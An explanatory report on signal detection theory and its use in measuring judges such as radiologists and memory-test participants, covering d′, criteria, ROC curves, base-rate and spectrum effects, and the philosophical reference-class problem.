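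Researchers who believed in thresholds knew that guessing inflates sensitivity and corrected for it with the formula (H − F) ÷ (1 − F). The formula gives A 81% and B 96%, so B gains from being willing to say "old". *Signal-detection methods in personality and perception* lists faults of threshold measures, including that such corrections fail and that the results depend on the experimental method.

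Swets showed that other familiar measures have the same problem. Equally good judges with different criteria will have the same percent correct, or the same Youden's index, only if their hit and false-alarm rates lie on a straight line. Anyone who uses these measures to compare ability is assuming a threshold, often without realising it. Swets graded them "D". He gave d′ a "C" because it assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, and reserved "B" for measures that allow different widths. Later researchers have tested the equal-width assumption and others in the model, with mixed results.

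### The ROC curve and confidence ratings

The bowed graph is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from work on electronic receivers. It shows H against F for every possible criterion. If d′ is 2, a criterion one standard deviation below the halfway point gives a sensitivity of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. At the halfway point the rates are 84% and 16%, and one standard deviation above it they are 50% and 2%. Participants A and B are thus at different places on almost the same curve. A higher d′ bends the curve closer to the top left corner, where H is 100% and F is 0%. Someone who cannot tell the cases apart stays on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

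An experimenter can trace the curve by asking someone to be stricter in one session and more lenient in the next, or by changing the rewards. An easier way is to ask how confident the person is. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems, of whom 51 had disease. The reader used a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". An analyst can draw the line between yes and no at any of four places, so one set of ratings gives four pairs of rates.

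| Ratings counted as a yes | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely abnormal | 65% | 3% | 2.20 | 0.72 |
| Probably abnormal or higher | 86% | 22% | 1.85 | −0.17 |
| Questionable or higher | 90% | 33% | 1.74 | −0.42 |
| Probably normal or higher | 94% | 43% | 1.74 | −0.70 |

The reader looked at the images only once, but their sensitivity ranges from 65% to 94% depending on the cutoff. The value of d′ varies less, though it is not constant. Some of its variation may be due to chance, since the top row includes only two false alarms, and some may occur because the two curves have different widths.

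The Bristol family doctors' three-point form works the same way. With only "dementia" counted as a yes, their d′ is 1.37 and c is 0.53. Counting "impaired but without dementia" as a yes as well gives a d′ of 1.04 and a c of −1.17. The more lenient criterion accounts for the whole gain in sensitivity. If anything, d′ fell, although in a study of this size the fall could be due to chance.

### Why the area under the curve is a percentage correct

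The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, has a simple interpretation in terms of a different kind of test, the two-alternative forced choice. The judge sees one case with the condition and one without it, and has to say which is which. The judge doesn't need a criterion, because they can pick the case with the stronger evidence.

The area equals the percentage of these choices that are right. If the judge uses the evidence from one healthy patient's scan as the criterion, the sensitivity is the share of diseased patients with stronger evidence. That share is also the chance that the judge would choose correctly between this healthy patient and a random diseased one. As the judge repeats this with each healthy patient, from the most suspicious-looking to the least, the false-alarm rate rises in equal steps from 0 to 1. The average sensitivity over these steps is both the area under the curve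 and the average chance of a correct choice.

Hanley and McNeil's reader rated 51 diseased and 58 healthy patients, who make 2,958 possible pairs. The reader gave the diseased patient the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the same rating to both patients in 310. Counting each tie as half right brings the total to 2,642, or 89.3%. Joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines gives the same figure, an area of 0.893. A smooth curve gives about 0.91, because the five-point scale hides some differences that the reader could see.

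Hanley and McNeil stress that this argument doesn't depend on the shape of the two curves, which makes the area safer than d′ when the curves may not be bell-shaped. If the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, the two measures are interchangeable, and a d′ of 2 corresponds to an area of 0.92. Participants A and B, who scored 84% and 74%, should both be right about 92% of the time when choosing between an old face and a new one.

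Landy notes that people in forced-choice experiments often favour one position, such as the second of two sounds, so the method doesn't remove bias completely. The area under the whole curve also includes performance at false-alarm rates that no one would tolerate in practice. A breast screening programme that recalls about 1% of women gains little from knowing how well its radiologists would perform if they recalled half.

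### Where the criterion ought to be

The best criterion depends on how common the condition is and on the values and costs of the possible outcomes. Let V_H be the value of a hit, C_M the cost of a miss, V_CR the value of a correct rejection and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. Saying yes instead of no is better by V_H + C_M if the condition is present and worse by V_CR + C_FA if it is absent. The judge should therefore say yes when, given the evidence, the probability that the condition is present times (V_H + C_M) is greater than the probability that it is absent times (V_CR + C_FA).

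The odds given the evidence are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, as in the inspector example. So the judge should say yes when the likelihood ratio of the evidence is greater than

β* = [P(absent) ÷ P(present)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) ÷ (V_H + C_M)]

This likelihood ratio compares the heights of the two curves at one amount of evidence, while the earlier ratio, H divided by F, describes all the evidence that leads to a yes. The inspector's flags taken together have a ratio of 8, but the weakest evidence the inspector will act on has a ratio of only about 1.6.

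For equally wide bell curves, the logarithm of the height ratio is d′ multiplied by the distance from the halfway point. The best criterion is therefore

c = ln β* ÷ d′

If a judge has a d′ of 2, the condition has a base rate of 1%, and a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm, then β* is 99, its logarithm is about 4.6, and the best c is 2.3. The table gives the expected results for 10,000 cases, of which 100 have the condition.

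| Criterion | Hits | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| c = 1.15 | 44 | 56 | 158 | 214 |
| c = 2.3 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Always says no | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The judge who makes the fewest errors catches only about 10% of the signals. This judge has the same ability as the one who catches 84%, and uses it in the best way for these stakes, but would seem much worse to someone who looked only at sensitivity. When a condition is this rare and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, even a good judge does little better than always saying no.

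Few people would want a cancer screening programme to treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best c falls to 1.15 and the judge should catch 44% of the cases. If it is 99 times as bad, that exactly offsets the rarity of cases, and the best c is 0.

So a bias is not in itself a fault. In *Good bias*, Stafford gives the example of fire alarms, which go off for burnt toast because their makers prefer false alarms to missed fires. Every alarm must have some setting, and Stafford points out that even a bias of zero assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad. One can't call a judge's criterion wrong without stating the base rate and the stakes.

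The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how bad one error would have to be relative to the other for a given criterion to be the best one. In the first batch, where 10% of items were faulty, the factory inspector's criterion would be the best one if missing a fault were about 5.6 times as bad as flagging a sound item. The factory's owner can then discuss whether that figure is right.

People often fail to choose the best criterion. According to Landy, observers typically move their criterion in the right direction when the base rate or the payoffs change, but not far enough. They may misjudge the probabilities, or their internal evidence may not follow a bell curve, in which case the formula gave the wrong criterion for them. Choosing a criterion is particularly hard for baggage screeners and radiologists, because bombs and cancers are rare, which calls for a high criterion, but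 missing one is terrible, which calls for a low one.

### Lusted, Metz and Swets

The American radiologist Lee Lusted brought the theory into medicine. In 1960 he plotted the error rates from earlier studies of chest X-ray readers and found that misses and false positives traded off along a curve. This offered a possible explanation for the disagreements that Yerushalmy had treated as a nuisance, since readers of similar ability would disagree if they used different criteria. Lusted later recommended ROC analysis to other doctors.

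In *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis* (1978), Charles Metz, of the University of Chicago's radiology department, explained to doctors how to use the ROC curve. He presented it as a simple but complete description of how the true-positive and false-positive rates change with the threshold. He also thought that no one could predict how well doctors would diagnose disease with an imaging machine from the machine's physical properties, so researchers had to test people looking at real images. The curve would then describe the performance of the person and the machine together.

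John Swets, who had worked with Tanner on the first experiments, wanted to apply the theory more widely. In a review of medical imaging studies, he presented the ROC as a way to measure diagnostic accuracy free of judgemental bias. In a 1986 paper, he extended the argument to product inspectors, weather forecasters, stockbrokers, librarians and admissions officers, all of whom have to choose between two possibilities that are easy to confuse. In a companion paper, he collected ROC curves from perception, memory, medical imaging, weather forecasting, aptitude testing and polygraph lie detection. His working hypothesis was that one model, in which the evidence is continuous and the judge controls the criterion, would fit all of them best.

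*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory to model tasks in which a job candidate has to check work. The tasks are part of a proposed test of how well people work with an AI assistant.

### Ability and policy

The second view's central claim is that d′ describes a person's ability, while c describes a policy the person can change. If this is right, instructions, rewards and expectations should affect c but not d′.

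Some experiments turn out this way. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a recent one in which people searched for rare targets and some received false feedback about their performance. The "Bad" feedback group raised more false alarms than a control group, but d′ did not differ significantly. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. A 1973 review by Swets gives the theory broader support. In several areas of psychology, researchers had thought they were measuring changes in how well people could discriminate, but ROC analysis showed that the changes were in how people decided.

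Poor discriminability and bias need different remedies. Swets came to see two ways to improve diagnosis, making it more accurate and putting the threshold in a better place. Suppose a hospital thinks its younger radiologists recall too many healthy women. It can ask them to be stricter, which costs almost nothing, but they will miss more cancers. If it wants fewer recalls without extra misses, it needs better training or better images, which are slower and more expensive. Sending the radiologists on a course would waste money if their only problem was a low threshold for recall.

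This advice assumes that a radiologist can change her c when asked. Her value of c doesn't show whether she can, because it is calculated only from her answers. A negative value could come from a deliberate policy, or from something in how she sees the images that makes healthy tissue look suspicious.

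## The third view: the rates belong to a person in a setting

According to the third view, a radiologist has a sensitivity, a d′ and a c only for particular kinds of images read in particular conditions. Anyone who quotes a single figure for her has averaged over some set of cases, often without saying which. The argument is partly statistical and partly drawn from philosophers, who have tried since the 1970s to say what makes a way of forming beliefs reliable.

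### One judgement, many descriptions

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it mostly leads to true beliefs. Ordinary perception and good reasoning are reliable, unlike wishful thinking and hasty generalisation, which mostly lead to false beliefs. Philosophers call this theory reliabilism. It allows some beliefs to be more justified than others. Someone who saw a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards is more justified in believing it was a mountain goat than someone who glimpsed it from far away, because distant glimpses are more often mistaken.

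A single act of looking is either right or wrong. As Goldman points out, only a type of process, which can happen many times, can be right 80% of the time. So anyone who wants to attach a rate to a judgement must first say what type of judgement it is, and every judgement belongs to many types. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman called Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. She is using her eyes, identifying a tree from the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since window glass is solid. These types of process differ greatly in how often they lead to the truth. The generality problem is how to decide which one should count.

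A doctor's judgement raises the same problem. Suppose a doctor at the end of a long shift has to say whether a rash on a 30-year-old's face is shingles. Suppose also that a laboratory has checked all the doctor's earlier cases, so the doctor's sensitivity is easy to calculate.

| Earlier patients who had shingles | Number | Recognised by the doctor | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 400 | 340 | 85% |
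| Seen in the last two hours of a shift | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Under 40 | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Under 40 and seen in the last two hours | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| The same, with the rash on the face | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Every row correctly describes the same doctor, and today's patient fits all of them. The narrower rows look more relevant, but they contain fewer patients, and four out of four is compatible with a long-run rate as low as 40%. An even narrower description would fit only this patient on this evening, and the rate would then be 0% or 100%, depending only on whether the doctor got it right. Goldman saw this difficulty in his own theory and did not resolve it.

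Goldman's reliability is the share of beliefs that are true, so for a "yes" it is closer to positive predictive value than to sensitivity. This difference doesn't matter here, because one could draw up the same table for predictive value or specificity.

The same difficulty affects any probability for a single case, and philosophers call it the reference-class problem. It matters in medicine because doctors use figures from groups to treat individuals. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller has suggested that doctors should interpret such probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misidentifies the real issue and so doesn't solve it. A doctor who bases a degree of belief on past records must still choose which records to use.

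### Attempts to pick the right description

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general rule, rather than choosing a type for each case after deciding whether the belief is justified. Its verdicts must be plausible. And it must really be about reliability, which rules out a theory with only two types of process, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence".

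William Alston proposed that psychology can settle the matter because only one type of process is at work in the person's mind. Conee and Feldman replied that a pot of water boiling at sea level fits three descriptions: water boiling at sea-level pressure, water boiling, and a liquid boiling. All three are physically real. Similarly, Smith's habit of calling this leaf shape "maple" is part of a broader ability to name trees by their leaves. Conee and Feldman thought the prospects for any solution were "worse than bleak".

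Lyons gives a more detailed psychological answer in *Algorithm and Parameters*. He combines the narrowest mental procedure that produced the belief, which he calls the algorithm, with the values of any general psychological variables that affect it, such as attention, mood and arousal. He leaves psychologists to determine where one procedure ends and another begins. They have evidence that people recognise faces by a different process from other objects, but nobody thinks people recognise ukuleles and candles by different processes.

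On this account, the end of the shift should count if tiredness affects how the doctor processes what she sees, but the day of the week should not. It's less clear whether the patient's age and the position of the rash should count, because they describe the case rather than the doctor's state of mind. Lyons treats the choice of environment as a separate problem and does not try to solve it. His example is a process that yields mostly true beliefs beside some rocks but not a few feet away. This is a reasonable division for philosophy, but for someone scoring a doctor, the environment includes the patients and is often what differs most between clinics.

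James Beebe's statistical proposal is to use the broadest class of cases that no further relevant fact could divide into groups with different rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reports an objection by Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson, who argue that the proposal either fails to pick out a single class or keeps dividing classes until reliability is the same thing as truth. In the shingles example, continued division would leave a class of one patient.

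Others start from how people talk. Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had reached them. The viewers tended to choose the same verbs, and they judged beliefs more justified when they thought the process more reliable. This is good evidence that people share a way of sorting judgements. But if most people would say that the doctor "looked at the rash", that doesn't give a hospital a reason to use the 85% figure when it wants to know how well the doctor does at the end of a shift.

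Some philosophers reply that the problem isn't special to reliabilism. Juan Comesaña argues that every theory of justified belief must explain what it is to base a belief on evidence, and that this explanation faces the same problem. In later work, Goldman describes a man who watches a friend sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. The man can reasonably conclude that her technique is reliable, even if he can't say exactly what it is. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts reliabilism among the leading accounts of justification and looks at versions that combine it with theories that base justification on evidence.

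The basketball example is probably the most useful reply for anyone who has to score people. A hospital needs a doctor's record on cases like the ones she is about to see, not the one true description of her. But accepting this reply means accepting much of the third view, because the 80% was for shots from certain places in a certain gym, and nobody would expect the same figure from twice the distance.

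### Easy cases and hard cases

The statistical argument starts from the fact that some cases are easier to judge than others. People with a disease range from barely ill to obviously ill, and some people without it have another condition that looks like it. Changing this mix changes sensitivity and specificity, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. In 1947, Neyman supposed that X-ray readers never missed severe tuberculosis and caught about 54% of moderate cases. If half of the tuberculosis cases are severe and the rest are moderate, the readers' sensitivity is 77%. If only a fifth are severe, it is 63%.

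Sensitivity can change along with the base rate even if the base rate has no effect on the judge. A specialist hospital may see more patients with a disease than a family doctor does, and at a later stage, when the disease is easier to recognise. Specificity may be lower there, because the patients without the disease were referred for looking as if they had it.

Von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, give real figures for one source of difficulty, breast density. They studied 54,808 women who had mammograms in the Copenhagen region in 2012 and 2013. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and cancers found up to two years later counted as misses. The table gives the first reader's results, with d′ calculated from the published counts.

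| Breast density | Women with cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly fat) | 113 | 72.6% | 98.6% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 245 | 68.2% | 96.6% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 184 | 62.0% | 96.4% | 2.1 |
| 4 (very dense) | 36 | 44.4% | 97.0% | 1.7 |
| All | 578 | 65.6% | 97.1% | 2.3 |

Many radiologists served as first reader, so these figures are averages across them. The densest group had only 36 cancers, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 28% to 62%. Still, a standard test for a trend across the four groups gives a p-value of about 0.002, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The second readers' sensitivities rise slightly and then fall, at 62.8%, 66.5%, 58.7% and 38.9%.

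The overall sensitivity is an average of the four group figures, weighted by each group's share of the cancers:

(0.196 × 72.6%) + (0.424 × 68.2%) + (0.318 × 62.0%) + (0.062 × 44.4%) = 65.6%

The weights have to be shares of cancers rather than shares of women. The group with the least dense breasts had 28% of the women but only 20% of the cancers.

Suppose a reader with these four sensitivities moves to a clinic for women with dense breasts, where the four groups have 5%, 25%, 45% and 25% of the cancers. Her overall sensitivity drops to 59.7%, though she reads every kind of image as well as before. A colleague at the new clinic whose sensitivity is three percentage points higher than hers in every group would score 62.7%. Someone who compared that with her old figure of 65.6% would conclude that the colleague was worse.

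That clinic is an extreme case. Von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues also report that in the Swedish city of Malmö, 16% of women were in the least dense group and 8% in the densest. If cancer were as common in each group there as in Copenhagen, and the readers equally good at finding it, their overall sensitivity would be 64.0% instead of 65.6%. So ordinary differences in density between screening programmes probably matter little. Differences in other things that make a cancer hard to see, such as its size, could add to the effect.

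Signal detection theory doesn't avoid the problem. In the Danish figures, d′ falls from 2.8 in the least dense breasts to 1.7 in the densest. We should expect this from the theory, because d′ measures the distance between the two kinds of case, which depends on the cases as well as the judge. The area under the ROC curve has the same weakness. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018) notes that a prediction model can discriminate poorly just because the patients are all alike.

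### Rare targets and long sessions

People's judgements depend partly on how often they find something. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they are common, which researchers call the prevalence effect. So far this report has assumed that the judge treats each case the same way wherever it turns up.

This undermines the usual way of calculating predictive values, which assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes. For the factory inspector's second batch, with 10 faulty items in 1,000, the formula predicted that 7.5% of flags would be right. Suppose instead that the inspector gets used to seeing sound items and becomes stricter about flagging, so that c rises from 0.22 to 0.8 while d′ stays at 2.12. The inspector now catches about 6 of the 10 faulty items and flags 31 sound ones. About 16% of the flags are right, roughly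 twice the predicted share, but the inspector also misses 40% of the faults instead of 20%.

It can be sensible to become stricter when targets are rare, since the best criterion rises as the base rate falls. The false-feedback experiment described earlier also suggests that the criterion is what changes.

Time on the job can have a similar effect. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied why radar and sonar operators missed rare signals near the end of a watch. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional larger jumps. Detections fell by 10% to 15% in the first half hour, then more slowly. In most later studies, false alarms fell along with detections and d′ hardly changed. But d′ can drop too, particularly when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with something held in memory. Adding artificial signals that resemble the real ones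 reduces the decline in detections, which fits the idea that people look less hard, or demand more evidence, when they rarely find anything.

The best evidence from medical practice is a study of 2,937,312 mammogram readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, looked at where each reading came in a batch, which is a run of readings without a break of 15 minutes or more. They adjusted for the time of day, the day of the week and differences between radiologists. The table gives d′ and c calculated from their adjusted rates.

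| Position in the batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60th | 87.7% | 95.2% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.81 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The radiologists' d′ hardly changed, while c more than doubled. They seem to have distinguished cancers from healthy tissue equally well throughout, but to have required more evidence before marking anything as suspicious. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a long run of normal mammograms lowers the expectation of finding a cancer. Radiologists also read faster, with the median time falling from 35 seconds at the 10th reading to 23 seconds at the 150th, but this accounted for only about 17% of the effect on cancers found.

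The effect is small for each woman. Between the 10th and 150th readings, false positives fell from 54 to 43 per 1,000 readings, while missed cancers rose from 0.60 to 0.66 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The sensitivities are also too high, because the study left out cancers that both radiologists missed.

Backmann and colleagues left the first three readings of each batch out of this analysis because colleagues had apparently sometimes told radiologists which women to look at first. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in those positions, against 3.8 after the 66th. Their unadjusted sensitivity in the first three positions was 93.2%, which reflects the tips as well as their own ability to spot cancer.

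Defenders of the second view can accept most of this. They never claimed that c was fixed, and the Norwegian radiologists' stable d′ supports their view. But those radiologists were doing one kind of work, with a similar mix of images throughout, and the Danish results show how much d′ can change when the images change.

### Harrell's objection

The biostatistician Frank Harrell thinks doctors would be better off if nobody taught them sensitivity and specificity, except as examples of how not to think about a problem. Both rates start from whether the patient has the disease, which is what the doctor is trying to find out. Harrell (2017), in *Clinicians’ Misunderstanding of Probabilities Makes Them Like Backwards Probabilities*, compares this to a baseball announcer who sees a batter get a hit and then gives the chance that the batter is left-handed. Fans can already see which hand the batter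 uses, and they want to know the chance of a hit.

Harrell would directly estimate the probability of disease given everything the doctor knows, such as the patient's age, sex and test results. In a group of patients followed from the start, researchers can do this without calculating sensitivity or specificity. They could treat a radiologist's opinion in the same way, and estimate the chance of cancer when a particular radiologist says that a 60-year-old woman with dense breasts has it. This takes the setting into account, but someone still has to choose which facts to include, so the reference-class problem remains.

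Doctors who commented on the article defended the older rates. One argued that sensitivity and specificity are much the same in different populations because they reflect the physical and chemical properties of the test, so doctors can combine them with whatever base rate applies. Harrell warned against assuming that the rates are so constant. The first argument may hold for a blood test, but it is weak for a radiologist, whose rates changed with the density of the breast and the length of the batch.

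A better defence of the rates is that they are useful for comparing radiologists. When researchers compare two radiologists on the same images, they already know which women had cancer, so it makes sense to start from that fact. Predictive values would be harder to interpret because they depend on how many cancers the researchers put in the set. At the Spanish radiologists' average rates, about 29% of positive readings would be right in the set they read, but only about 2% if cancer were as rare as in the Danish programme.

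The Danish programme allows a comparison of this kind because the first and second readers saw the same women. The first readers, normally the junior ones, found 65.6% of the cancers and the second readers 61.6%. But the first readers also marked more healthy women as suspicious, 2.9% against 2.4%, and d′ was 2.3 for both. The first readers seem to have been more willing to call a case suspicious rather than better at seeing cancer. They had the higher sensitivity at every level of density, so a different mix of densities would not have reversed the order.

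With other pairs of readers, the mix of cases could change which one does better. Suppose one radiologist finds 80% of cancers in fatty breasts and 50% in dense ones, while another finds 70% and 65%, and both raise the same number of false alarms. If four-fifths of the cancers are in fatty breasts, the first radiologist finds more of them overall, 74% to 69%. If four-fifths are in dense breasts, the second finds more, 66% to 56%.

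## Whether the evidence inside the observer fits the formulas

The Danish first and second readers had the same d′, which suggested they were equally good at detecting cancer. That conclusion depends on the formula for d′, which assumes that evidence comes in degrees and follows two bell curves of equal width. Nobody can observe the evidence inside a radiologist's head, so researchers test these assumptions indirectly, mostly in experiments on memory and vision.

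### Every score carries a theory

In the face-memory example, participant A had a sensitivity of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and participant B had 98% and 50%. To compare their memories, we need to know how many old faces B would recognise with a false-alarm rate as low as A's, which the data don't show. Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring memory is harder than you think* that every common score relies on a theory of memory to estimate this number.

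| Score | A | B | B's implied sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 84% | 74% | 64% |
| Correction for guessing, (H − F) ÷ (1 − F) | 0.81 | 0.96 | 97% |
| d′ | 1.99 | 2.05 | 86% |

A has the better memory according to percent correct, and B according to the correction for guessing. According to d′ they are about equal.

The correction for guessing relies on high-threshold theory, the strict threshold theory described earlier, in which new faces never cross the threshold and the ROC is a straight line.

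Swets showed that percent correct assumes a threshold too, and the two-high-threshold model explains why. *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* describes this model, in which people sometimes detect that an old item is old, sometimes detect that a new item is new, and otherwise guess. Suppose both kinds of detection have probability p, and a share g of the guesses are "old". Then H = p + (1 − p) × g and F = (1 − p) × g, so H − F is p however often the person guesses "old". With equal numbers of old and new items, percent correct depends only on H − F, so it doesn't change either. Of the three scores, only d′ assumes a curved ROC.

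### Raising a memory score by changing the instructions

Researchers who study visual working memory, which holds a few objects in mind for a few seconds, often use a threshold score called K. They show someone N coloured circles, then show one circle again in either the same colour or a different one. H is the share of unchanged circles that the person calls "same", and F is the share of changed circles that the person calls "same". K is N × (H − F), which the researchers interpret as the number of items the person remembered.

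Suppose someone sees eight circles and has an H of 50% and an F of 10%, which gives a K of 3.2 and a d′ of 1.28. The person then says "same" more readily, until misses and false alarms are equally common. If memory is all-or-none, the extra "same" answers are guesses, so H and F rise by the same amount, to 70% and 30%. K stays at 3.2 and d′ falls to 1.05. If memory is graded, as signal detection theory assumes, H and F rise to 74% and 26%, which leaves d′ at 1.28 but raises K to 3.8.

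*You Cannot "Count" How Many Items People Remember in Visual Working Memory* (Williams, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) tested these predictions on two groups of 50 students. One group received ordinary instructions. After any block of trials with more misses than false alarms, the other group also received a message urging them to say "same" more often. Median K was 29% higher in the second group, while d′ was only 1% higher. In a repeat with six circles, 80 people per group and a visual mask to disrupt any lingering image, K was 14% higher and d′ was 4% lower.

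The researchers excluded 41 of 141 people from the first experiment under rules set in advance, mostly for performing close to chance. With everyone included, K was still 16% higher and d′ was 5% lower, but the evidence was no longer decisive. The evidence that K rose is much stronger than the evidence that d′ stayed the same. The researchers calculated that the data favoured no change in d′ by only about 2 to 1 in the first experiment and 3 to 1 in the second.

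People with a higher K tend to do better on tests of reasoning. If K partly measures willingness to say "same", some of this link may come from differences in criterion rather than memory, as Brady and colleagues suggest.

### What defenders of thresholds reply

Most of the curved ROCs in memory research come from confidence ratings. Defenders of threshold models argue that people with all-or-none memories might still spread their answers over a rating scale because the scale is there, which would curve the ROC. Bröder and Schütz (2009) called the arguments against the two-high-threshold model premature. Researchers can also move the criterion without ratings, by changing the proportion of old items. According to Williams and colleagues, such experiments have sometimes supported threshold models and sometimes signal detection theory.

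Kellen and Klauer (2015), in *Signal Detection and Threshold Modeling of Confidence-Rating ROCs*, devised a test that needs few extra assumptions. It examines how confident people were about words they had studied but failed to recognise. If memory is all-or-none, people are only guessing about these words, so their confidence shouldn't reflect how well they had learned them. According to the University of Basel, the results favoured all-or-none states.

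Williams and colleagues reply with confidence ratings of their own. People gave nearly all their answers with the highest confidence when they had one colour to remember, and spread their ratings out only when they had more. If the spread came from a habit of using the whole scale, it should have appeared with one colour too. Highly confident mistakes also rose from 0.7% of trials with one colour to 12% with six, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which every mistake is a guess. *Sometimes memory misleads* uses the speed of people's errors to argue that memory can point to the wrong answer, which high-threshold theories don't allow.

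Duncan Luce's low-threshold theory allows new items to cross the threshold as well as old ones. Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016) noticed that the debate about memory had ignored this theory, and set out to test it. Under this theory, a strict person says no to some items that crossed the threshold, and a lenient person says yes to some that didn't. The ROC is therefore two straight lines that meet at a corner, which is hard to tell from a curve when the data are noisy. Luce's theory can also explain why K rises when a reluctant person says "same" more often. But under the theory d′ should usually rise as well, and it barely changed in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

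Some all-or-none theories allow that the underlying evidence is continuous, but claim that the mind sorts it into a few states before deciding. That matters for a theory of memory, but someone scoring a judge mainly needs to know the shape of the ROC. Brady and colleagues find that memory ROCs range from nearly straight to strongly curved, and recommend d′ as the default if a researcher has only yes-or-no answers.

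Dual-process theories combine both kinds of memory. People recollect some faces outright, perhaps remembering where they saw them, and judge the others by a graded feeling of familiarity. Suppose someone recollects 30% of the old faces and has a d′ of 1 for familiarity. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the person also recognizes 16% of the other old faces by familiarity, so overall sensitivity is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.16, or 41%, and the usual formula gives a d′ of 1.8. With a false-alarm rate of 50%, sensitivity is 89% and d′ falls to 1.2, even though the person's memory is the same.

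The shape of the ROC doesn't settle this dispute either. Ashby (2024) notes in *On using the fixed-point property of binary mixtures to discriminate among models* that dual-process and single-process theories predict similar ROCs, and proposes a different test. If people's responses are a mixture of two types, some value, such as a particular response time, may be equally common in both. Changing the proportions of the mixture can't change how common that value is, so the distributions from different conditions should all cross there.

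### When the two curves have different widths

Evidence often varies more in cases where the correct answer is "yes" than in cases where it is "no". In a face recognition test, for example, some studied faces leave a strong impression and others a weak one, while new faces lack this source of variation. If the curve for the "yes" cases is wider, d′ changes with the criterion even though the judge's ability doesn't.

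The usual remedy is d_a, which divides the distance between the centres of the curves by an average of their widths (the root mean square). If s is the spread of the evidence without the condition divided by its spread with the condition, then

d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

When the spreads are equal, s is 1 and d_a equals d′. Otherwise s is the slope of the ROC after converting both rates to z values, so calculating it requires at least two pairs of rates. The reader of CT images in the earlier example provided four pairs. A line through the strictest and most lenient pairs has a slope of about 0.72, which gives the following results.

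| Ratings counted as a yes | d′ | d_a with s = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely abnormal | 2.20 | 1.94 |
| Probably abnormal or higher | 1.85 | 1.88 |
| Questionable or higher | 1.74 | 1.85 |
| Probably normal or higher | 1.74 | 1.94 |

The first and last values of d_a match because the line goes through those two points, but the middle two are also close. Using d_a removes most of the variation seen in d′, but the slope is uncertain because the top row has only two false alarms.

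Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, examined 11 datasets in which people said whether they saw a faint target. The evidence varied about 1.4 to 1.5 times as much when the target was present as when it was absent. They suggest this is probably because nerve cells' firing becomes more variable as it gets stronger. Average d′ was 1.85, but average d_a was only 1.43 when calculated from confidence ratings and 1.36 from response times. The gap was larger for people with stricter criteria. Some of the gap may instead arise because ratings and response times often carry less information about accuracy than the standard theory predicts, which also lowers d_a.

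The response-time method treats a fast "yes" as a more confident one, so it can produce several pairs of rates from an ordinary yes-or-no task. This is useful with children or animals, who may not be able to give ratings. Across people, d_a from response times correlated with d_a from ratings at 0.88 on average.

An error in d′ can matter a great deal in research on unconscious perception, where a d′ of zero may count as proof that someone couldn't detect a target. Miyoshi and colleagues give the example of an observer with a true d_a of 0.39 and evidence that varies 1.5 times as much when the target is present. If a lenient criterion leads this observer to say yes on 84% of the trials without a target, they also say yes on 84% of the trials with one, so the calculated d′ is zero.

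Unequal widths could also affect the conclusion about the Norwegian radiologists, whose d′ hardly changed during long batches of mammograms while they became stricter. If the evidence for cancer varies more than the evidence for healthy tissue, becoming stricter should by itself have raised their d′. If their s matched the CT reader's, their d_a would have fallen from 2.73 at the 10th reading to 2.60 at the 300th. Their ability could therefore have fallen slightly despite the steady d′, but this is uncertain because the Norwegian data don't provide a value for s.

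Equal widths are sometimes a good assumption. In a separate experiment with confidence ratings, Williams and colleagues found slopes of 1.06 with three colours and 0.96 with six. Tasks in which people choose between two patterns, such as upward and downward motion, also tend to give symmetric curves.

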